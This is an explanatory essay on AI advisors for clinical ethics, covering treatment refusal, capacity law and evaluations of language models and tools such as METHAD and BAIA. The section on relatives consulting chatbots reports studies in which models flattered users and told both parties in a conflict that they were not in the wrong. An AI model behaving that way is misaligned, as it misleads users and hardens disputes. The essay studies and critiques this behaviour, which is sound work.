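The 82% figure is correct only if, among other things, the predictor's errors are independent of the evidence behind the 60%. If someone typed Denise's story about the nursing home into the predictor, that story gets counted twice, and the figure is too high.

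The predictor must also be right 75% of the time both among patients who want to stop and among those who want to continue. If 75% of people like Irene would want to stop, a program that predicts "stop" for all of them is 75% accurate, but its answer would have been the same whatever Irene wanted. If the ethicist had already taken account of what people like Irene usually choose, her estimate should stay at 60%. A hospital considering such a product should ask for its accuracy in each group.

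The children may also start with different estimates of what their mother would want. If Denise was 85% sure that her mother would want to stop, she should be 94% sure after seeing the same prediction. If Paul was 30% sure, he should now be 56% sure. Both have updated correctly and their estimates are closer, but Denise is nearly certain that their mother would want to stop, while Paul thinks it only slightly more likely than not.

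Even a much better predictor would only provide evidence about Irene's wishes and would have no authority over her care. The surrogate statutes give the decision to a person, who owes the patient a duty and can be challenged, replaced or taken to court. They also tell surrogates to find out what the patient wanted if they reasonably can, so a surrogate could properly consult a predictor. She would still have to decide what to do with the result. At 82%, stopping treatment has nearly a one-in-five chance of ending a life Irene wanted to keep. Continuing would more probably impose months of treatment she would have hated. The probability doesn't settle which mistake is worse. Some patients would also rather have their daughter decide, even if a program were more likely to be right.

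An advisor that predicts a patient's choice should state what data it used, how accurate it is when it predicts acceptance of treatment and when it predicts refusal, and whether it drew on anything the family has already said. It should give the prediction after the relatives have described the patient in their own words, because they may stop trying to remember once they see a figure like "82%".

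### When each relative consults a chatbot

Denise and Paul can each ask a chatbot at home long before any hospital buys a predictor. Earlier research on sycophancy suggests that each will get an answer that agrees with them.

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on requests for personal advice and on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. On average, the models protected the user's self-image 45 percentage points more often than human respondents did. The researchers also gave the models both sides of the same moral conflict, each told in the first person. In 48% of cases, the models told both the person at fault and the person wronged that they were not in the wrong.

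Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than humans did, including when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Participants who got flattering answers became surer that they were right and less willing to make peace with the other person. They also rated those answers as better and trusted the model more, so users are unlikely to notice the problem and complain.

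These were mostly quarrels between friends, partners and roommates. Companies have since replaced the models, and a newer one may behave better. The 48% is therefore not an estimate of how often chatbots would back both of Irene's children. But a dispute between surrogates has the features that seem to produce the effect. Each user tells a sincere story that contains nothing false but leaves out the other person's reasons.

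Denise might write that her brother can't let go and is making their mother suffer. Paul might write that his sister wants to give up on a woman who fought her way off a ventilator last winter. If each gets a warm and well-argued reply, both will arrive at Thursday's meeting more certain of their positions and better able to phrase them. One of them may say that the AI agrees. The AI's agreement is weak as a second opinion because it adds almost nothing to what that person already believed. The ethicist can find out how little by asking what he or she typed.

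To avoid making this worse, an AI advisor can say plainly that it has only one person's account. Before it assesses anything, it can ask Denise what Paul remembers and what he is afraid of, and then state his position in terms he would accept. It should not guess which of them is lying or in denial, since it has no way to know. It can sympathize with Denise as much as she needs without telling her she is right about her mother. For example, it can say "This is a terrible thing to have to think about," which takes no position on the ventilator.

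A hospital that runs its own advisor can do more, because the advisor can hear from both children. Each could give an account separately, and the advisor could then prepare one page for the meeting that lists Irene's remarks by date, with who heard each one and what was happening at the time. Denise and Paul would both correct the page before anyone else saw it. The advisor must not pass on anything either of them said in confidence, such as Denise's worry about Paul's drinking, and it should tell them at the start what it will share. Auditors can check such a system by giving it the same case from each side and comparing the answers.

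If Denise has only an ordinary chatbot, she can still get better answers from it by leaving out which side she is on, or by describing the case as a nurse might, with both remarks and no adjectives. Better still, she can have it help her write a message asking her brother exactly what their mother said to him last winter.

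## Refusal of treatment

Irene's children had to reconstruct her wishes because she could no longer state them. When a patient can state her wishes, the law in the US and England is settled. An informed adult with decision-making capacity may refuse any treatment, including one that would save her life, without giving a reason. In *Wye Valley NHS Trust v Mr B*, a judgment of England's Court of Protection, Jackson (2015) called treating such a patient without her consent a criminal assault, even if the doctor means well. In Massachusetts, doctors restrained a woman with severe asthma and put a breathing tube down her throat over her objections. In *Shine v Vega*, Marshall held for the state's highest court that doctors need a patient's consent even in a life-threatening emergency.

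A balanced options map would mislead here. Suppose a capable woman of 50 refuses dialysis and her doctor asks an AI advisor what to do. A map might list accepting her refusal, sedating her and starting dialysis, and asking her husband to consent, with a respectable reason for each. But sedating her to start dialysis is unlawful, and her husband has no power to consent for her. Listing these options beside the first would suggest that the doctor has a choice to make. The advisor should tell the doctor that the decision is hers. She may still want an options map herself, since she might not know that she could try dialysis for a month and then stop.

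Before giving that verdict, the advisor should ask what the patient has been told and who told her. University Hospital Southampton describes an English case in which a mother pressed her daughter to refuse a blood transfusion. The court held that misinformation or another person's influence can make a refusal ineffective. US courts recognize a few state interests that occasionally outweigh a capable patient's refusal, such as protecting her young children.

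### Doubtful and fluctuating capacity

Most disputes over refusal are about whether the patient has capacity. Under the Mental Capacity Act for England and Wales, a person lacks capacity if an impairment of the mind or brain makes them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a choice. US clinicians assess much the same abilities, and pay particular attention to whether the patient grasps that the facts apply to them. The law in both places presumes that an adult has capacity, so whoever doubts it has to show that it is missing.

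The Massachusetts Appeals Court's *Grace R. Lane vs. Rosaria Candura* (1978) is a leading US case. Mrs. Candura, a 77-year-old widow, had gangrene in her right foot and lower leg. She agreed to an amputation, withdrew her consent on the morning of the operation, agreed again when a doctor she had known for years persuaded her, and soon refused again. Her mind wandered, her sense of time was distorted, and she wouldn't discuss the operation with some people. But she knew that refusing would probably kill her. She had been unhappy since her husband died, earlier operations had failed to stop the gangrene, and she didn't want to live as an invalid. The court held that confusion about other things matters only if it impairs the patient's understanding of this choice, and that an unwise or wavering decision doesn't prove incapacity.

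The court contrasted Mrs. Candura with the patient in a Tennessee case, *State v. Northern*. Both women refused an amputation, and Mrs. Candura understood that she could die as a result. The Tennessee patient also chose to live, without appreciating that she couldn't do so and refuse the surgery.

Two psychiatrists disagreed about Mrs. Candura's competence, and both attributed their disagreement to philosophy. One thought patients deserve the benefit of the doubt about their own lives, and the other had spent his career keeping people alive. A finding about capacity can therefore contain a value judgment that looks like a clinical fact. If a user reports that "psychiatry says he lacks capacity," the advisor should ask which ability is missing and what the patient said or did that showed it.

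39 Essex Chambers' *Heart of England NHS Foundation Trust v JB* (2014) summarizes an English case with assessment errors that an AI advisor could easily copy. A woman with schizophrenia resisted surgery on her leg after losing a gangrenous foot. One doctor wrote that she couldn't clearly show she had considered amputation, and another wrote that one had to be certain of her capacity. Both reversed the burden of proof, because the hospital had to show that she probably lacked capacity. The judge required only a broad, general understanding and found that she had it. He added that people often respond to a choice between bad options with indecision or avoidance. An advisor drafting a capacity note shouldn't write that a patient is "unable to fully understand" an operation, since hardly anyone could meet that standard.

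Some patients have capacity in the morning and lose it by evening. Local Government Lawyer's *Fluctuating capacity, the “longitudinal approach” and practical dilemmas* points out that the Mental Capacity Act doesn't expressly deal with this. Its code of practice helps somewhat. According to *Common obstacles challenges and barriers*, guidance from Mersey Care, an English health trust, staff should assess people at their best if they can, and may be able to delay the decision until then. The Utah Legislature's *Presumption of capacity*, in force since January 2026, requires a clinician who finds incapacity to base the finding on a contemporaneous examination, so confusion the night before would not be enough.

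Waiting for a time when the patient can decide works for a single decision, such as whether to have an operation, but less well for a long illness. *Fluctuating capacity* reviews *Royal Borough of Greenwich v CDM* (2019), an English case about a 64-year-old woman with a personality disorder and diabetes. It uses the case to distinguish micro-decisions, such as whether to take tonight's insulin, from macro-decisions, such as how to manage the diabetes. On a good day, a person might be able to decide about tonight's insulin but not about managing the diabetes, because that decision also has to hold on her bad days.

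### Whether higher stakes demand more capacity

The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock argued that a patient needs more capacity to refuse a life-saving operation than to refuse a minor one. In their view, a capacity standard balances respect for a person's choice against protection from harm, so the standard should be higher when the choice risks more harm. Lord Donaldson similarly said in the English transfusion case that a more serious decision requires greater capacity.

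Under a sliding standard, a patient could have enough capacity to accept an amputation but too little to refuse it. Critics such as the philosopher Mark Wicclair object that the patient has to understand the same facts either way. A sliding standard may also let doctors override refusals they dislike while appearing only to assess capacity. Mrs. Candura's case gives some support to this concern, because nobody questioned her competence until she withdrew her consent.

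Part of the disagreement goes away if one separates how much ability the patient needs from how sure the assessor should be that he has it. Let p be the probability that he has capacity, A the harm of operating on a capable man against his will, and B the harm of letting a man die because of a refusal he didn't understand. Honoring the refusal does less expected harm when

pA > (1 − p)B, or equivalently p > B ÷ (A + B).

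If harms A and B are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If B is three times as bad as A, it is 75%. A doctor who reasons this way wants stronger evidence in a grave case, but doesn't ask the patient to understand more.

The ratio of A to B is itself a value judgment, and people will disagree about it too. A man who dreads nursing homes may think A much worse than his surgeon does. The Mental Capacity Act avoids the problem by applying the same standard, the balance of probabilities, to every decision. New York's *Public Health Law Section 2994-C* seems to favor the patient more, since the attending practitioner must find incapacity "to a reasonable degree of medical certainty." An AI advisor should apply the local standard as written. When the stakes are high, it can reasonably recommend a second assessor and a longer conversation, but it should not set the patient a harder test.

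### A man with a gangrenous foot

Ray is an invented patient, a 71-year-old retired bus mechanic with diabetes, in a New York hospital. He has gangrene in his right foot, and his surgeon wants to amputate below the knee. Without surgery, she expects the infection to kill him within two or three weeks. If she waits past Thursday, she may need to cut above the knee. Ray refused on Monday morning and again on Tuesday. By seven each evening he thinks he is in his old apartment, and on Monday night he told a nurse, "Fine, take it off." On Tuesday afternoon a resident asks the hospital's AI advisor whether Ray's daughter, Carol, can sign the consent form.

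Nobody has assessed Ray's capacity yet, but the advisor can already say quite a lot:

> Carol can't consent for him at this point. New York law presumes that Ray can decide, and he has refused. He was confused on Monday night, so what he said then isn't a safe basis for surgery. Someone should assess him tomorrow morning, when he is usually clearest, with his glasses and hearing aid on. Tonight, I'd ask the team to look for a treatable cause of the confusion, such as the infection, a drug or low blood sugar. They should keep offering antibiotics and pain relief, which he hasn't refused. Because the surgeon is worried about Thursday, I'd line up a second assessor now in case the first is unsure. If he suddenly gets worse, you should call the attending physician at once and tell her about both his refusal and the doubt about his capacity.

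On Wednesday the assessor should explain the situation in short, plain sentences and ask Ray to put it in his own words. Ray needs to convey that his foot won't recover, that the surgeon wants to remove it, and that he will probably die if she doesn't. If he says "I'll keep the foot and be home in a month," that would be a bad sign, because it repeats the mistake in the Tennessee case. He only has to remember the facts long enough to decide.

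He should also be able to connect them to something he cares about. If he says that his brother lost a leg and spent his last year in a nursing home, that counts as weighing, even if the surgeon thinks Ray would do better than his brother. She should tell him so, and he may still say no. The assessor should see him without Carol for part of the time, in case someone has frightened him or told him something false.

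If the attending practitioner finds that Ray lacks capacity, she must also assess the cause and extent of his incapacity, and how likely he is to regain capacity. If antibiotics are likely to restore it by Thursday morning, the team should ask him again then.

An AI system can't assess a patient's capacity from the chart. *Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment* (Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues, 2026) tested models on written cases against the recommendations of a Turkish medical board. Even a model that always matched the board would depend on what somebody else had noticed and written down.

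If Ray has capacity on Wednesday and still refuses, the advisor should advise the team not to amputate. It can then help the team set out his remaining options, such as antibiotics and wound care, hospice, or the operation if he changes his mind. Mrs. Candura's hospital was ready to operate if she agreed, and the court approved of that. As in the dying woman's case, the team should also record his wishes for a time when he can no longer decide. New York lets a hospital act on a patient's refusal of life-sustaining treatment if it was made in writing, or orally during his stay before two adult witnesses, one of them a practitioner affiliated with the hospital. Without such a record, if Ray says "take it off" while confused, a night team might treat that as his latest decision.

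If he has capacity and consents, the surgeon may go ahead. She should operate in the morning if possible, so that she can check with him first.

Suppose that Ray lacks capacity even at his best, because he insists that the foot is healing. If he has appointed no agent, Carol becomes his surrogate, but the answer to the resident's question is still no. Under New York State's statute, Ray's objection prevails over Carol's decision unless a court finds that he lacks capacity and makes any other finding needed to authorize the treatment, or there is another legal basis for overriding him. According to FindLaw, state law similarly gives priority to a patient's objection over a decision by an agent he appointed. The advisor should send the team to the hospital's lawyers that day. If a second practitioner must concur about Ray's capacity but disagrees, and the two practitioners can't resolve it,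 the question goes to the ethics review committee.

A judge would then face the contested question of whether to force the operation on a man who is fighting it, as Jackson did in *Wye Valley*. Mr B was 73, had a long-standing mental illness, and heard the voices of angels and the Virgin Mary. His foot was so badly infected that he would probably die within days without an amputation, but he might live about three years with one. He believed the leg would get better if people let him use it, and Jackson found that he lacked capacity.

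The hospital argued that Mr B's wishes deserved very little weight because they were closely tied to his illness. An independent psychiatrist very narrowly favored surgery and said that his colleagues would probably disagree widely about it. The official who represented Mr B in court also supported the operation. Jackson talked with Mr B at the hospital for over an hour and refused to allow the amputation, writing that a finding of incapacity is not an "off-switch" for a person's rights. Mr B had opposed amputation for about a year. Staff would have had to sedate him during the operation and for some time afterward. His recovery would have required cooperation that he was unlikely to give, and he would never have lived in his own home again.

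A court could reasonably treat Ray differently. His confusion is recent, whereas Mr B's beliefs had been part of him for decades, and Ray has a daughter who could help him recover. An options map that includes both forced surgery and comfort care is appropriate at this point. It should include how staff would get Ray through the operation and weeks of rehabilitation if he kept resisting, because that affects whether surgery would do him any good.

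### Refusal and mental illness

Mr B's doctors had detained him for psychiatric treatment that May, but his hospital still needed a court's permission to amputate. Detention for a mental illness doesn't by itself remove a person's right to refuse treatment for a physical one. The leading English case is 4PB's *Re C (Refusal of Medical Treatment)* (1993), about a man with chronic paranoid schizophrenia in a secure hospital who refused to let surgeons amputate his gangrenous leg below the knee. The judge barred the operation, then or later, without his written consent, because nobody had established that schizophrenia stopped him from understanding the treatment's nature, purpose and effects. The Independent reported that doctors had put his chance of survival without surgery at no better than 15%, but he recovered with the more conservative treatment he had accepted. His survival illustrates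 why staff should keep offering whatever care a patient will take, though it doesn't prove that he chose well.

Treatment for the mental illness itself follows other rules. England's Mental Health Act lets clinicians give detained patients many psychiatric treatments without consent, even if they have capacity. New York's highest court held in *Rivers v. Katz* (1986) that, except in an emergency, the state may force antipsychotic drugs on a committed patient only after a court finds, by clear and convincing evidence, that the patient can't make the decision. The court must also weigh the treatment's benefits against its side effects and consider less intrusive alternatives.

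Critics of the English rule ask why a man who has capacity may refuse a life-saving operation but not a drug for his psychosis. Its defenders reply that psychosis sometimes endangers other people, and that a capacity test can miss an illness that affects a person's values. A woman with severe anorexia may explain accurately that she could die and still care more about being thin. Clinicians disagree about whether that preference is her own or a symptom.

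An advisor asked about a psychiatric refusal should find out which treatment the patient is refusing, whether he is detained, and whether anyone is in immediate danger. It can then explain who has to authorize treatment over his objection. It can also ask why he objects, since a patient who hates how one drug makes him feel might accept another.

### Advance refusals and present behavior

Ray's refusal in the morning conflicts with his "take it off" at night, and in dementia a conflict like this can last for years. In England and Wales, an advance refusal of life-sustaining treatment binds doctors if it is written, signed and witnessed, states that it applies even if life is at risk, and covers the situation that has arisen. It stops being binding if the person later does something clearly inconsistent with it. *HE v A Hospital NHS Trust* (2003), decided before the present statute, is an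 example. A young woman had signed a refusal of blood as a Jehovah's Witness. Her father said she had since become engaged to a Muslim man and promised to return to Islam, and the judge held that the refusal no longer stood.

It is harder to know what to do when a patient's behavior changes only after she has lost capacity than when her views change while she still has it. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with dementia who seemed to enjoy every day, and supposed that she had earlier asked for no treatment if she ever reached that state. He thought doctors should follow her request because it expressed her view of her life as a whole. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser answered that Margo no longer has those concerns and does have an interest in continuing a life she enjoys.

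An AI advisor can't settle whether a patient's earlier refusal still applies when her present behavior seems to conflict with it, but it can ask what the behavior means. A patient may pull at a feeding tube only because it hurts, and smiling at visitors doesn't amount to consent to surgery. The advisor should ask when the patient wrote the refusal, which situations she had in mind, and whether she foresaw being content. If the answers leave real doubt, the advisor should refer the question to whoever has the authority to decide it and suggest treatment that the team can later stop.

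The Uniform Law Commission's model act lets someone with a recurring mental illness write instructions for her psychiatric care and choose to make them binding in an acute crisis, when she may be demanding the opposite. This protects her from a decision she expects to regret, but staff may have to follow a form she signed two years earlier while she loudly objects.

### Adolescents

Parents in most US states make medical decisions for patients under 18, with exceptions for certain treatments and certain minors. Illinois added a broader exception in *In re E.G.* (1989), in which a 17-year-old Jehovah's Witness with leukemia refused transfusions with her mother's support. The state's supreme court held that a minor may refuse life-saving treatment if there is clear and convincing evidence that she is mature enough, though a judge must weigh her right against the interests of the state and her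 parents. English courts give adolescents less control. In *Re W* (1992), about a 16-year-old with anorexia, the Court of Appeal held that a court can override a minor's refusal even if she is old enough to consent to the same treatment.

The English rule resembles the sliding standard for capacity, since it accepts a teenager's consent more readily than her refusal. Its supporters want to keep her alive until she is an adult and can decide with more experience. Opponents reply that she has little choice if only one answer counts. Overriding a refusal is easier to defend for a leukemia that doctors can probably cure than for a fourth round of treatment with a 5% chance of success, or for the twice-daily HIV drugs that the nurses in the earlier case would have had to force on a 17-year-old.

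The advisor should ask which state the hospital is in, how likely the treatment is to work, what the patient's parents think, and whether anyone has talked with her alone. Her age may determine who can legally consent, but the team can't judge from it how well she understands her illness. If she and her parents all refuse a treatment that would probably save her, the hospital needs a lawyer quickly, because the treatment may require a judge's order.

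### Parents who refuse for a child

Parents have less freedom to refuse treatment for a child than for themselves. If a child needs a treatment immediately to survive, the advisor should give a verdict in favor of it. Doctors can treat the child despite the parents' refusal in an emergency, and can otherwise ask a court to order treatment. In *Custody of a Minor*, decided in Massachusetts in the same year as Mrs. Candura's case, the parents of a toddler with leukemia had stopped his chemotherapy. The state's highest court upheld an order to resume it because only chemotherapy offered a substantial chance of a cure.

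People disagree about how bad a refusal must be before the state steps in. One view applies the best-interests standard directly, so a judge orders whatever is best for the child. Many pediatric ethicists prefer a harm threshold, under which parents may make a second-best choice unless it exposes the child to serious harm that treatment would probably prevent. The two views lead to the same decision about the toddler with leukemia, but they can lead to different ones when treatment is grueling and uncertain, as in the 1991 Delaware case *Newmark v. Williams*. Christian Science parents refused chemotherapy for a three-year-old with an aggressive lymphoma. Doctors gave it about a 40% chance of success and expected it to be very toxic, and the state's supreme court declined to order it.

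For a case like that one, the advisor can present treatment, refusal with good comfort care, and perhaps a short trial of treatment, as long as the child's doctors consider each acceptable. It should give the odds with and without treatment and say how soon delay would start to lower the chance of cure. It should also ask what the parents object to, because some parents who refuse chemotherapy have a particular fear, such as infertility, that an oncologist can address.

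### How language models have handled refusals

Parents who refuse a transfusion for religious reasons are such a standard example that a language model may answer the familiar version and miss what the user wrote. According to Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, *Pitfalls of Large Language Models in Medical Ethics Reasoning* (Soffer, Sorin, Nadkarni and Klang, *npj Digital Medicine*, July 2025) tested several commercial models on slightly altered versions of well-known puzzles and ethics cases. One version of the transfusion case stated that the parents had already consented, but many models still recommended overriding their refusal. An altered riddle stated that an injured boy's surgeon was his father, but some models answered that the surgeon must be his mother, which is the solution to the original riddle.

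An advisor could make the same mistake with a hospital chart, because a patient may refuse on Monday and consent on Wednesday. Before recommending anything, the advisor could quote the most recent entry that records the patient's decision, along with the entry's date and author. A nurse would then see immediately if the advisor was relying on the wrong decision. Nobody seems to have repeated the altered cases on newer models, so it is unknown how often current systems make this mistake.

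Mugu and colleagues tested models on patient autonomy more broadly. They wrote 44 hypothetical cases with yes-or-no answers, including seven on refusal of treatment and six on capacity to consent. In one case, a 79-year-old man with chest pain and a history of heart attack refuses help from the ambulance crew his wife called. He is in distress but knows who and where he is, and the question is whether the crew should take him to the hospital. Five physicians from emergency medicine, surgery and radiology answered all the cases, and their majority answer became the reference.

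The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. They then revised the prompts, for example by adding worked examples or rephrasing the question, until they could not reduce mismatches any further.

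| Model | Matches before (of 44) | κ before | Matches after (of 44) | κ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 27 | 0.32 | 39 | 0.77 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 26 | 0.14 | 40 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 22 | 0 | 38 | 0.73 |

At the start, the physicians agreed well with one another (κ = 0.77), and so did the models (κ = 0.73). But the models' fairly consistent outlook differed from the physicians'.

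The improvement is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers adjusted the prompts and measured the results on the same 44 cases. Some of the new wording also pointed toward the answer. In one case, a teacher brings in a nine-year-old who broke her elbow at school and needs non-urgent surgery. When asked whether the surgeon could proceed, Gemini answered yes, on the grounds that surgery was in her best interest. When asked instead whether the surgeon had "the necessary consent and authority," it answered no. A clinician who already knew to ask about consent would have had little need for the advisor. The reference panel included no ethicists, and all three models are now out of date.

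Still, the elbow case is a good reason to settle who may decide before weighing the options. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) found that models tended to favor autonomy when the prompt presented the decision as the patient's, and welfare when it presented the decision as the clinician's. A resident who asks "Should we amputate?" could therefore get a different answer from one who asks "Can Ray refuse?"

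Somewhat newer models also disagree with one another. *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* (Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026) gave five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 60 short dilemmas three times each. On the 33 cases that involved autonomy, any two models gave the same yes-or-no answer 76% of the time on average, and the five models did not all agree on 18 of them. Each model was more consistent with itself, giving the same answer all three times in 85% to 100% of all 60 cases. A doctor who checks an answer by asking the same model again will therefore usually get the same answer, even when another model would give the opposite one.

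The researchers set no correct answers, and the typical case was only 18 words long, so the disagreement doesn't show that any model was wrong. On a question like the one in *Newmark*, a split among models may reflect real disagreement among people. But if models split over whether a capable adult can refuse dialysis, some of them are wrong about the law.

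## Building and training the advisor

What a model learned from largely determines whether it gets the law on refusals right and whether it presents close questions as close. One research team fitted a small program to published ethics cases. Another group's proposal would have AI agents apply several ethical methods to the same case. In one experiment, researchers gave a chatbot a few real consultation notes. Hospitals that use a general-purpose chatbot also adopt its developer's rules about contested questions. Any of these sources can lead an advisor to misjudge when to give a verdict.

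### METHAD and past verdicts

METHAD, the proof-of-concept program that scores a treatment from zero to one, came out eight months before ChatGPT. Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022) explain how they built it in *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*. They wanted it to cover a much wider range of dilemmas than the only earlier attempt they knew of, which dealt mainly with capable patients who refuse helpful treatment.

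The user fills in 20 fields. Some describe how much the treatment could lengthen or improve the patient's life, what harm it could do, and how likely each effect is. A slider records whether the patient cares more about the length or the quality of his life. Other fields give his age, his capacity on a four-step scale, how closely any advance directive fits the situation, and how well his surrogate knows his wishes. The researchers left out justice because people don't agree on a theory of fair distribution.

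These values feed a fuzzy cognitive map, a diagram of causes and effects that a computer can run. METHAD's map has 21 nodes and 54 connections. Some nodes hold facts about the case, others stand for autonomy, beneficence and nonmaleficence, and one holds the recommendation. Each connection has a weight, which is positive if one node raises the other and negative if it lowers it. At each step, every node multiplies the values it receives by their weights, adds them up, and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1:

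new value = f(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ).

Here the a's are the values of the nodes that feed into it, the w's are the weights, and f is an S-shaped curve, commonly f(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ). The program repeats this calculation until the values settle. Meier and colleagues counted a final score of 0.5 or more as approval of the treatment.

In an example with invented weights, a man capable of making his own decisions refuses an operation that would probably save him. The recommendation node receives 0.9 from beneficence, with a weight of +2, and 0.95 from his refusal, with a weight of −3. The total is −1.05, which the curve converts to 0.26, so the program advises against operating. If the weight on his refusal were only −1, the total would be 0.85 and the score 0.70, and the program would advise operating on him against his will.

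Early on, when capable patients refused very beneficial treatment, METHAD's scores for treating them anyway were 0.3 to 0.6 higher than the ethicists' answers. Meier (2026) explains in *Large Language Models versus Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Solving Moral Dilemmas* that most patients in the training cases wanted the treatment that would help them, so autonomy and medical benefit rarely conflicted. The team fixed the problem by adding variations in which autonomy decided the case. A program like this learns how often a consideration settles cases in its data, which may be quite different from how much that consideration should count.

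The researchers found the weights with a genetic algorithm, which starts with random sets of weights, keeps those whose scores come closest to the given answers, combines them, and adds occasional random changes. The answers were for 69 cases from published collections. The researchers chose these cases over court rulings, which depend on legal factors that don't matter ethically, and public surveys, which can't capture enough detail. Many of the published cases included a suggested solution. For the rest, the team's own ethicists supplied the decision they thought an ethics committee would most likely reach.

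The team trained the program on two-thirds of the cases and tested it on the remaining third, then repeated this with different splits. It agreed with the ethicists on 92% of the training cases and 75% of the new ones. Results varied a lot by type of case.

| Type of case | Number of cases | Agreement on new cases |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of treatment | 11 | 92% |
| Withholding or withdrawing treatment | 14 | 83% |
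| Consent in minors | 11 | 81% |
| Advance directives and consent in adults | 13 | 75% |
| Pregnancy, abortion and the beginning of life | 8 | 68% |
| Requests for futile treatment | 9 | 60% |
| Mental health | 3 | 27% |

Each test round included only about three futility cases and one mental health case, so the results in the lower rows are close to anecdotal. Still, the program did best on refusals, where the law and most ethicists agree, and much worse on futility, where they often disagree. Kusterbeck quotes the bioethicist Craig Klugman asking what happens in the 25% of cases where METHAD and the ethicists differ. The test can't settle this, because a mismatch might be the program's error, or another group of ethicists might have sided with the program.

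Fitting a program to past verdicts hides disagreement because each case has only one answer attached. If a committee voted five to four to stop a ventilator, the published case may record only that it advised stopping, and the program gets the same answer as it would from a unanimous vote. Averaging graded answers doesn't solve this. Suppose ten ethicists all mildly favor a treatment and rate it 0.6. In another case, six rate the treatment 1 and four rate it 0, which also averages 0.6. The family in the second case needs to hear that four ethicists strongly object and why, but the program receives the same number for both cases.

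Meier and colleagues argue that a score near the middle indicates a borderline case that needs closer scrutiny, and that users can inspect the map to see which principles drove the result. Both are advantages over an opaque program. But Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, objects that the map doesn't specify what "autonomy" or "best interest" means in a given case, and that a cut-off of 0.5 is arbitrary. An ethicist can see that autonomy lowered the score, but not whether the program relied on the patient's clear refusal or on a daughter's guess about what the patient would want.

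METHAD can also only score a treatment that the user chooses, so it won't suggest a three-week trial that nobody has thought of. It can't ask whether anyone has tested the patient's understanding or refer a dispute between siblings to the right office.

Meier thinks the ideal tool would combine METHAD's numerical verdict with a chatbot's ability to give reasons. That could work where one course is clearly right. In a contested case, a score of 0.62 with three fluent paragraphs of reasons might be worse than either alone, because the number makes a judgment about how to weigh competing values look like a measurement. For now, Meier would leave real decisions to people and use both kinds of system for teaching.

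### BAIA and several ethical methods

A system could avoid depending on a single ethical method by applying several. Dutta Roy (2025), in *Bioethics Artificial Intelligence Advisory (BAIA)*, proposes a framework that combines principlism with two other approaches. Casuistry reasons from earlier cases, much as a judge reasons from precedent. Narrative ethics starts from the stories that patients and families tell about what is happening to them. BAIA has four steps:

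1. The ethics team gathers the medical facts, the patient's preferences, his quality of life and the wider circumstances, and interviews relatives and staff.
2. The system looks for a similar past case to serve as a paradigm.
3. It draws "mattering maps" of what the patient and family care about most and how they got to this point, and weighs the four principles.
4. It works through "what if" scenarios, estimates how likely each outcome is, and makes a recommendation.

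Software agents would do the work and could query other programs, including METHAD and Delphi, an experimental system for moral judgments. A person would supervise, and other tools would monitor for bias.

BAIA has an advantage over METHAD because people talk with the family before the software analyzes anything. But its search for past cases has the same weakness as METHAD. If the closest case ended with doctors stopping treatment, the record may not show that half the committee disagreed. Consulting METHAD could add to the problem. In one of Dutta Roy's two examples, a family wants every possible intervention for a gravely ill man whose doctor thinks further treatment may be futile, and METHAD handled that kind of case poorly.

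Using several methods also means someone must decide how to weigh them when they conflict. The principles might support stopping treatment while the family's story supports waiting for a son to arrive. Dutta Roy writes that the system will synthesize the information, but gives no rule for doing so. Whoever writes that rule, or a prompt in its place, will decide how much weight a story gets against a principle. An options map could avoid some of this by showing what each method adds and letting the people involved weigh the results.

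BAIA has not been tested on real patients. Dutta Roy describes how the framework would handle two published cases, the second about 22-month-old conjoined twins. He predicts that it would reduce clinicians' moral distress and make decisions more consistent, but he has measured neither. He names use on actual cases as the next step. In the twins' case, he expects that the system may not find a good earlier case to learn from. Hospitals often call an ethicist because a case is unusual, so this problem could be common.

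### Learning from consultation notes

A much cheaper approach is to paste some good consultation notes into a chatbot and ask it to write one like them. In one experiment, researchers gave ChatGPT one, two or five de-identified notes from an academic medical center and asked for an analysis and recommendations on a test case. They then repeated this with only the analysis and recommendation sections of the notes. The researchers called this training, but it only added examples to the conversation and didn't change the underlying model.

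Two raters scored the results with the *Ethics Consultation Quality Assessment Tool*, or ECQAT, which the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) developed to judge consultations from their written records. Raters consider how well the record states the ethical question, whether it contains the relevant information about the case, and how good its analysis and conclusions or recommendations are. They then give one overall score from 1 (poor) to 4 (strong). A score of 3 or 4 is acceptable.

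| Notes supplied | Score with full notes | Score with analysis and recommendations only |
|---|---|---|
| One | 2.5 | 3 |
| Two | 1.5 | 2 |
| Five | 2.5 | 1 |

Only one of the six answers reached an acceptable score. Scores in the second column are lower with more examples, but the first column shows no such pattern. A single test case can't show whether a lower score came from the number of notes, the particular notes added, or ordinary variation between chatbot answers.

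The ratings may also be unreliable. The half points suggest that the figures are averages of two whole-number scores. If so, each 2.5 means that one rater found the answer acceptable and the other didn't, since the only pairs that average 2.5 are 2 with 3 and 1 with 4. Such disagreement is common with ECQAT. *Finding the Right Tools for Assessing Quality of Clinical Ethics Consultation* (Magnus) reports that reliability between raters was 43% on the four-point scale and 74% when they only had to pass or fail a record. In *Training to Increase Rater Reliability When Assessing the Quality of Ethics Consultation* (Pearlman, Alfandre and colleagues, 2018), 28 ethics consultants took a six-session course on the tool. Their accuracy improved, but by the end only a minority matched the experts' scores at least 80% of the time.

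Even a reliable score would apply only to the document. Magnus asks whether judging documentation is a valid way to judge a consultation, and the question matters more when the consultant is software. A human consultant who writes that the patient "seems at peace with her decision" has usually met her, but a chatbot can produce the same sentence by copying the style of its examples.

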